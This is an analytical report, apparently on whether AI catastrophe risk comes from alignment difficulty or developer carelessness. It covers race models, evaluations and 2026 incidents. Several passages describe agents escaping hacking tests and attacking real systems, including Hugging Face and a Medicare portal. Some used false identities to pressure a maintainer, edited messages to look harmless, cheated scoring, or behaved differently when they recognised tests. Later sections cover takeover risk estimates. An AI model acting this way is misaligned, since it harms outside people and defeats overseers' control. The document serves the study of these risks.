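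An 18-point reduction is still large and gives E3 some support, since one developer's caution does lower the risk. But the cautious developer loses the lead. Under Gan's formula, it would finish in 69 months and its rivals in about 20. It lowers the risk by leaving the race, which it could do from any position.

Rivals might also speed up when one developer slows down. In Gan's model, if one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the value of the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller. For three developers, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business, which is exactly what Gan assumes.

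Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, rivals in their model should slow down when one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, and every company can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing, though, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, which was a commitment of roughly this kind.

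The two models agree on the effect of the number of developers, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a new one adds to the industry's total. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers share a fixed pool of resources, and as more developers join, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, developers keep racing even when they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

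In the model, giving each developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the same critical number of developers. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few developers, extra resources can make the outcome safer by letting them invest in both speed and safety. This is an argument for concentrating development among a few developers with public support, and it does not depend on the leader being careful.

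### Better safety methods and faster racing

Gan's results on the productivity of safety research bear most directly on whether risk comes from difficulty or carelessness. He varied how productive a month of safety research is, kept everything else the same, and compared the risk at developers' original speed with the risk after they adjusted their speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Capability research after developers adjust | Risk after developers adjust |
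|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% if developers don't change speed. But racing developers raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Safety knowledge has already removed more of the future hazard, so another month of waiting removes slightly less. Developers still require a month of waiting to be worth 8.3%, so they speed up until it is again.

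In the earlier formula, better methods lowered difficulty by about 0.57 units, but developers also reduced their effort by about 0.14 units, which offset roughly a quarter of the gain. In Gan's other cases with better methods, the loss is between 26% and 34%. Difficulty and effort are therefore linked in this model, and a forecaster who assumes that developers will behave as before would overstate how much an alignment breakthrough helps.

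A harder problem also makes developers race faster. When safety research is 25% less productive, they put everything they can into capability, because they learn too little from a month of waiting to justify the delay. Among the cases Gan reports, developers are slowest at the baseline, and both better and worse safety methods speed them up. So developers are not necessarily most cautious when alignment is hardest.

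Even under the best common rule, developers speed up capability research when safety research becomes more productive. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, capability research rises from 0.06% to 0.22% of computing power, but the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Speeding up when the work becomes safer can be sensible, but the race makes developers speed up too much because each ignores part of the danger.

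#### The dangerous valley

Better methods could raise the risk before they lower it. This is the *dangerous valley*, which lies between a problem so hard that developers refuse to build and one that they have solved. Suppose the careful developer from the earlier table refuses to build whenever its chance of failing is above 30%. On the hard problem its chance of failing is 98%, so it doesn't build, and its risk is zero. If research then turns the hard problem into a middling one, with a 27% chance of failure, the developer builds and its risk rises from zero to 27%. The risk falls close to zero again only when further research makes the problem easy.

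Gan's table has no such valley, since the risk falls with every improvement, but his racing developers never refuse to build. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does produce a valley. It has two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits. If that risk is high, they can settle into *pacing*, advancing no faster than the threshold, but if it is low, each would rather race.

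Suppose that a firm's profits grow twice as fast with its own capability as they shrink with its rival's, and that the threshold rises at half of top speed. Let a unit of time be how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Permanent pacing then stops being an equilibrium when the hazard falls below 0.5 per unit of time, and racing at every turn stops being one when the hazard rises above 1. At a hazard of 1.1, two firms that start level at the threshold can pace along it and face no risk. If researchers cut the hazard to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that race have a 33% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. A further cut to 0.04 lowers that chance to 4%.

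Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours pacing. Gan's apparently opposite result comes from a different assumption about what safety research does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress raises the threshold more quickly, so firms that stay within it can grow faster and lose less by not racing. In Gan's model, all safety progress makes a given level of capability less dangerous, which weakens the reason to wait. A lower hazard also favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

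It is hard to say in advance which of the two effects a piece of alignment research will have. A method that certifies systems as safe up to some level of capability moves the threshold. A monitor that catches most misbehaviour in systems beyond that level lowers the hazard, and is more likely to tempt developers to go further. Even very fast safety progress would not be enough by itself to rule out racing, which remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards even when the threshold rises almost at top speed.

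### Whether developers could slow down together

Between the two borders in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm would prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race only gives up its lead. In one of their examples, a firm facing such a rival earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down for a while, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing at once. The same firm, with the same attitude to risk, is cautious or careless depending on whether it expects its rival to be cautious. An observer who saw only one of these outcomes could easily attribute it to the firm's character.

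Each firm keeps to pacing because it knows the other will start racing if it cheats, so firms need to notice cheating quickly. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and a long delay before release lets a firm build a large secret lead. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing breaks down once the delay passes a certain length. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could make a race more dangerous, but their model dealt with information about rivals' capabilities, whereas here the information is about whether a rival is still pacing.

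Trust between rivals also affects whether they stop. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that would quickly find out that its rival had stopped has a reason to let the rival stop first.

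Economists disagree about whether a large enough danger would restrain the race by itself. It can in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. Players in that race deploy early, as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe is. The result depends largely on whether a developer makes itself safer by stopping. If its rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the size of the disaster gives it no reason to stop.

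The main public agreement so far sets no limit on speed. On 29 September 2026, six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could lower the risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise capability research to 75% and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

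Gan's other remedy requires neither a speed limit nor fewer developers. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Sharing knowledge would then have the effect people hope for from concentration. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, so they keep some of their head start. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include.

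## Whether different developers' AI systems fail alike

Models of racing depend on assumptions about developers, but researchers can also test the AI systems developers have built. If difficulty determines the risk, systems from careful and less careful developers should misbehave about equally often in the same test. If care determines it, the careful developers' systems should misbehave less often.

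Nobody has yet seen a full alignment failure, so the tests measure smaller things, such as how often a model cheats, deceives people or attacks a computer it has no permission to access. If a model misbehaves in 29% of test runs, that does not mean its developer faces a 29% chance of catastrophe. The tests can show only whether different developers' models go wrong in similar ways and about equally often.

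### Why one comparison is not enough

Suppose one developer's last two models misbehaved in 5% and then 25% of runs, and a rival's misbehaved in 20% and then 10%. Both developers average 15%, but the first would look much safer in a test of only the older models and much more dangerous in a test of only the newer ones.

Comparing successive models from one developer guards against this mistake. A company's staff and policies usually change little in a few months, so differences between models it releases in that time show how much rates vary when the developer stays the same. If those differences are as large as the differences between companies, knowing who built a model is of little help in predicting how it will behave.

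Comparing developers' failure rates does not show how much care reduces failure. Two developers may have similar rates because neither can solve the problem or because they make the same effort. Their rates may differ because one model is more capable or because one training method happened to suit the test. Comparing the same model before and after extra safety work comes closer to isolating the effect of effort. A large improvement supports E1, the claim that risk varies with a developer's caution, rigour and resources. A small improvement after a lot of work would suggest that the problem is too hard for that kind of effort.

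### The same test for several developers

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated situations with obstacles to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the company's summary. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals. Anthropic called the misbehaviour consistent across the models and knew of no such case in real use at the time.

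This supports the argument from difficulty, because the developers' published safety practices differ a great deal. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. But D3 is a claim about equal odds, and finding the same behaviour in many developers' models doesn't show that it is equally common in them. The researchers also built the scenarios so that harmful action would help the model, which may have brought out a weakness that careful training would hide in ordinary use.

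*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents doing business with one another sent misaligned emails, such as proposals to collude, false claims or attempts at manipulation. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which measures how far a developer's models typically fall from their average.

| Developer | Models tested | Average rate of misaligned emails | Spread among its own models |
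|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |

The three developers' averages have a spread of only 2.2 points, while the spread among a single developer's models averages 10 points. Averages of so few models would typically have a spread of about 5.5 points by chance, even if the developer made no difference. The results therefore show no sign that the developer matters, but they don't rule out an effect, because the four-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could be wrong by 18 points or more in either direction. Individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and every model sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs.

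A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, points to the opposite conclusion. In July 2026, AISI reported on cheating in hacking exercises, where a model must find a hidden piece of text by an intended route. According to The Decoder, all five models tested took shortcuts or broke the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

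The two developers' average cheating rates differ by about four percentage points, more than any two models from the same company differ. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the other models had a similar number, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Anthropic's models therefore probably cheated less, perhaps because Anthropic trained them more carefully. But the lowest rate was still more than half the highest, so more careful training, if that was the cause, left most of the cheating in place.

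OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in early summer 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, which used simulations with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

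According to an unofficial summary of the findings, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while the other three OpenAI models were more worrying than comparable Claude models. Those three did worst on cooperation with harmful requests, which is as much a problem of misuse as of misalignment. Each company used tests it had designed itself, and may already have trained its own models on similar problems. eWeek quotes Anthropic's team as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

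These comparisons are weak evidence about care because most of the detailed results cover Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google, the three highest-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. If effort matters, the difference should be clearest between companies at the top and bottom of that index. The commerce study included one xAI model but left it out of the comparison of spreads, because a spread requires more than one model. Even if three fairly similar companies get fairly similar results, a much more careless company might not.

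*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of 37 behaviours, covers both closed models and models that anyone can download. It does not compare training methods, and it leaves tracking successive releases to future work.

### Successive models from one developer

AISI has since compared three OpenAI models on a harder test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios based on recent incidents. In each, a model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated everything that happened, so nothing reached a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off.

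In tests of whether a model would go outside the exercise and try to plant harmful code in an unrelated public software project, GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29%. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from fewer scenarios. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since a weaker model can fail to finish an attack it has begun, and models sometimes ran out of time at an early stage. The increase is still much larger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the cheating test.

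OpenAI's own tests rank Sol and Astra in the opposite order. Its safety overview for Astra states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, reports that one simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. Astra looks fairly safe at that rate, which is about one serious warning per 1,600 tasks.

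Both rankings can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor on most tasks but worse on a nearly impossible task that it could finish by forbidden means. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra got more warnings than Sol for searching for passwords. A single rate for each developer would hide such differences, and the ranking would depend largely on the choice of test.

Anthropic's models improved in comparable tests. The company recreated parts of its own 2026 incidents and reported that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

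In the earlier formula, the careful and careless developers were 2 units of effort apart. A fall from 80% to 30% corresponds to about 2.2 units, and the rise from Sol to Astra corresponds to about 1.8 units in the other direction. Successive models from one company can therefore differ by about as much as the imaginary developers did. We can't tell from the formula whether effort or difficulty changed. Anthropic may have trained its newer models more carefully, and OpenAI may have made a similar effort on a more capable model that was harder to align.

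Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They took a real incident in which Mythos 5 had targeted an outside software maintainer, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let each model continue in a simulation. They also asked the models directly whether an attack would do harm. Six of the seven, four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would harm real people.

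Mythos 5 did this most clearly. It kept attacking in every run after the researchers added 16 such facts, and in 3 of 25 runs after they also added an explicit instruction not to attack. It also gave invalid reasons for calling the maintainer a simulated character more often than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the group, produced no attacks to analyse.

Two companies trained models that could state a rule correctly and then break it during a long task, which favours the argument from difficulty. Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, built both Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, and the differences between them count against predicting a model's behaviour from its developer.

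### What extra safety work changed

The most direct evidence on effort comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme. It covers ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan the next attempt. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip, and each search for a method could last up to 48 hours.

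The researchers made it hard to win by cheating. Each agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. Its score combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. Another AI model read the agents' code and rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used test data.

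The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's announcement of the results, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers.

The human comparison is less fair than it looks because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also somewhat inflates the agents' result. The comparison with the untreated models is sounder and is the one that bears on E1.

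The work was also cheap, at about $960 plus the cost of the chips for five agents running for 48 hours, based on the paper's figure of about $4 an hour per agent. A developer that leaves such a failure untreated can hardly claim that it lacked the means to fix it. On the difficulty scale, these problems are within reach of modest effort, which supports E1 for the failures that researchers can already measure.

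Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because public tests for them existed. They left out problems where a researcher can't easily tell whether a fix has worked, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Yudkowsky and Hubinger expect the danger to come from these problems. The agents worked mostly on small models, although further runs treated all ten failures together in models with up to 72 billion parameters. When the agents optimised a single test, their gains did not generalise, so a developer that trains its model to pass one safety test may get a better score without a safer model.

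The small models came from five developers: Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The same search process worked on all of them, which suggests the remedies do not depend on one developer's training recipe. But the researchers paired each failure with one model, so the results don't show which developer's models were easiest to fix.

Evidence from the most advanced models is more limited. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, has generally declined across its released models. More alignment training reduced it on a test not used in training. Anthropic thinks this training may explain part of the decline, but did not find a single root cause for the behaviour.

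Clearer instructions also had a large effect. On the ten scenarios most likely to tempt Astra, Souly and colleagues recorded forbidden actions in 26 of 50 runs. When they added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. This improvement came from the tester's effort and didn't change the model. A reminder can also lose its effect. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to keep to the named systems, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since.

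### The incidents of 2026

Agents from several developers reached real computer systems without permission in 2026. Most of them were working on hacking exercises.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

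Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. The other two incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

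The research model stopped when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model carried on in most of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a fault in the test, then to a fault in the model. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. After a longer investigation of the same records, it blamed Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. It now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

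AISI had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

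Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates may overstate the difference between models because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and reused, so a single bad run may have led to several more.

AISI named several causes. The agent pursued its goal persistently, and the task was hard. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into thinking it could not succeed within the rules. AISI did not think the faulty prompt was the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI adds that the prompt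 listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

An OpenAI model also reached real systems during a test by the contractor Irregular. Hexnode, a software company, attributes this to a configuration error. Pistillo and colleagues also count incidents involving Google's and Meta's agents. With four developers affected, no single company's bad habits can explain all the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work afterwards.

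### Three explanations for the same incidents

The incidents fit well with the view that developers share a difficult problem. When a task was hard, models from competing companies used similar forbidden methods, and several gave similar bad excuses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends treating serious misalignment in any leading model as evidence about how difficult alignment is in general, because the theoretical causes are not specific to one company's way of training. It also proposes that developers explain why they don't expect the same fault in their own models. Anthropic's standard checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real.

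However, Mythos 5 was much worse than the models around it, and more alignment training helped. We would expect neither if difficulty were the only cause.

*Shared carelessness* is also a possible explanation. A wrong setting in one partner's exercises gave four Anthropic models internet access, and the earliest incident, in January, went unnoticed until August. AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and switched off their filters. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended.

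Sealing the tests would have prevented the harm but not made the models better behaved. In a sealed test, Mythos 5 would presumably have made the same choices against a simulated target. The incidents therefore combine failures of containment and alignment, and a developer could be careful about one but not the other. In several cases the faulty set-up belonged to a contractor or a government institute, so those cases are weaker evidence about the developer's own care. A shared supplier can also make failures coincide. One partner's mistake affected four models, much as a fault in a shared specification affected programs that separate teams had written.

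*Shared pressure* is harder to establish, because neither Anthropic nor AISI names competition as a cause. It could still underlie the other causes, since companies that release models every few months have little time to check a contractor's settings or think of new tests. Anthropic cites the incidents as one reason to slow AI development in a coordinated way, so that safety research can keep up. Competitive pressure explains AISI's mistake less well, because AISI sells no models and has no rivals but made the same kind of mistake as the companies. However, it may have to keep up with their release schedules.

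A company might neglect a contractor's settings because it is in a hurry, and discover the neglect only because its model was hard to align. Haste, carelessness and the difficulty of alignment would then all help explain the same incident. Nobody has yet made the comparisons needed to separate these causes, such as running the same sealed exercise on models from the most and least careful developers, or on models that one company trained with and without a deadline.

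### What today's failures cannot show

Counting incidents by developer would be misleading, because a company that searches harder finds more. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's work and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. AISI discovered its own incident because its security team noticed unusual traffic. A developer that kept poor records or published nothing could have fewer publicly known incidents than Anthropic even if its models were more dangerous.

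The failures so far have also been visible and mostly reversible. A human reviewer refused the harmful code in AISI's incident, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The software that Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. The agents wrote out much of their reasoning, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence, but AISI's agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless when challenged. A more capable system that concealed its aims from the start might never appear in such a record, so developers with similar rates of visible misbehaviour could differ greatly in hidden risk.

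Some models also recognise tests, which can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects that its alignment is being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well. It may also behave worse if it believes no real people are involved, because an attack then seems harmless. Souly and colleagues suspect that this drove some of Astra's behaviour. In Anthropic's recreated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

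If one developer's models are better than another's at spotting tests, comparing them may measure that skill as well as their alignment. Astra recognised simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their seven-model comparison. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a developer's models are aligned if they can recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has said it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same while attacking real people.

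## What published risk estimates assume

Tests of today's models measure how often they misbehave, but policymakers want the probability of a catastrophe, and for that they rely mostly on forecasters' judgement. Published figures range from well under 1% to near-certainty, partly because forecasters disagree about the danger and partly because they answer different questions. Readers can't tell whether a figure supports problem difficulty or developer carelessness as the source of risk without knowing which question the forecaster answered.

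### How to read an estimate

A risk estimate has an event, a condition and usually a deadline. The choice of event affects the figure. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, notes in a footnote that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. A forecaster could date it from an early step, such as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or from a late one, such as the deaths of more than a billion people. Two forecasters who expect the same future will give different figures if one counts only mass deaths and the other counts the loss of control over the data centre.

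The condition is whatever the forecaster takes as given. A *world estimate* has no condition, so it is the chance of the event regardless of who builds the systems or how they behave. An *effort estimate* is conditional on how much time and work go into safety, or on which rules developers must follow. A *leader estimate* is conditional on which developer is leading, or on what sort of developer it is.

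A world estimate is an average over everything the other two kinds would separate:

P(takeover) = sum over scenarios s of P(s) × P(takeover given s)

Two forecasters could both publish an estimate of 40%. One might think the risk is 40% however developers behave. The other might think it is 10% if developers take great care and 70% if they don't, and consider the two equally likely. The first accepts D3 and the second rejects it, so a world estimate, however high or low, can't count as evidence for difficulty or for carelessness.

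Conditional estimates are more useful, but the difference between two of them isn't always the effect of the condition. Suppose the risk without an international deal is 90% if the problem is hard and 40% if it is middling, and a deal would cut the risk by 30 percentage points in either case. If governments sign only after frightening incidents have shown them that the problem is hard, the risk is 60% given a deal and 40% given no deal, so the deal looks harmful although it would help in both cases. Forecasters rarely say whether they have corrected for this.

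### One number for the world

Carlsmith's 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He reached this figure by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
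| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Only the third step of Carlsmith's estimate is directly about difficulty, and it compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that developers would still be tempted to deploy. If he had been certain of that step, his total would have risen from 5% to about 13%. The rest of the gap to 100% mostly reflects his doubts about timing, about whether deployed misaligned systems would do serious damage, and about whether people would bring them under control in time. His 5% is therefore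 a poor measure of how hard he thought alignment was. He discusses at length how careless developers and a larger number of developers would add to the danger, but his final figure averages over these factors.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The new total doesn't show which steps changed, but raising the first two to 100% would have brought the old estimate only to 9.9%. If he kept the same steps, he almost certainly became more worried about difficulty, damage or control as well as about timing.

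Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain can make the risk estimate too low, which is a well-known weakness of the method. If a forecaster splits a nearly certain step into two and gives each an 80% chance, the total falls by more than a third. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

Other world estimates have even less structure. Gan compares two with the figures in his race model. In September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that an estimate that assumes a full-speed race should be higher than any of these. This is reasonable because a world estimate also covers futures in which nobody races or AI never becomes that capable, so a 10% world estimate and a 75% estimate for an all-out race can both be right.

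The medians can't be used in Gan's model without adjustment. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of the commercial prize produces the race he assumes.

### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares appear to hold the highest possible world estimate, but theirs is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They give no deadline for this. They argue, rather than assume, that it makes no difference who builds it, mainly because there is only a single critical try and because of the standard of work at every company. Of the forecasters here, they come closest to arguing for D3.

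Conduct still matters a great deal in one respect on their view, because the risk they describe disappears if nobody builds the AI. Someone who fully shared their view but expected a worldwide ban would publish a low estimate of the overall risk. The reply to their book disputes their near-certainty.

On such a view, it matters little who leads AI development. For example, in a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of its 2026 scenario, one commenter estimated a 98% chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. The same commenter estimated a 95% chance of extinction within three years if someone discovers a very efficient recipe for superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments have it.

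Yet this commenter was content for MIRI and two independent researchers, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, to continue their work, while granting that it carried some extinction risk. The commenter could not imagine anyone else discovering such a recipe before it was almost certainly too late. Even with an estimate of 98%, the commenter made an exception for these people because they approach the work differently.

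### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

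| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional on how fast capabilities grow, so they are neither pure world estimates nor pure effort estimates. Rapid progress leaves less time, and optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both mention that policy and society would have less chance to adapt. But rapid progress also means that a much more capable system exists, and a system that outperforms the best humans is harder for any developer to align. The fivefold rise is therefore compatible with both D1 and E1.

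The survey did not specify whether companies would be careful or careless, so forecasters must have made their own assumptions about how developers and governments would behave. Some of these assumptions show in their other answers. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would reach the 10% mark because they expected earlier disasters to force protective rules, so their low estimates don't imply that they think alignment is easy.

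The event being estimated also differs from alignment failure. It would exclude a takeover that left most people alive, but it might include mass deaths from a weapon that someone designed with AI's help.

Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. They gave it a 70% chance, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. The most common causes they had in mind were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These are largely misuse and mistakes, so the 70% is not a forecast of misaligned AI.

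### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes the clearest published claim that conduct matters. It sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, and adds a Plan E for the case where there is almost none.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
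| B | The US government, to protect its companies' lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company alone | The two to nine months of its own lead |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

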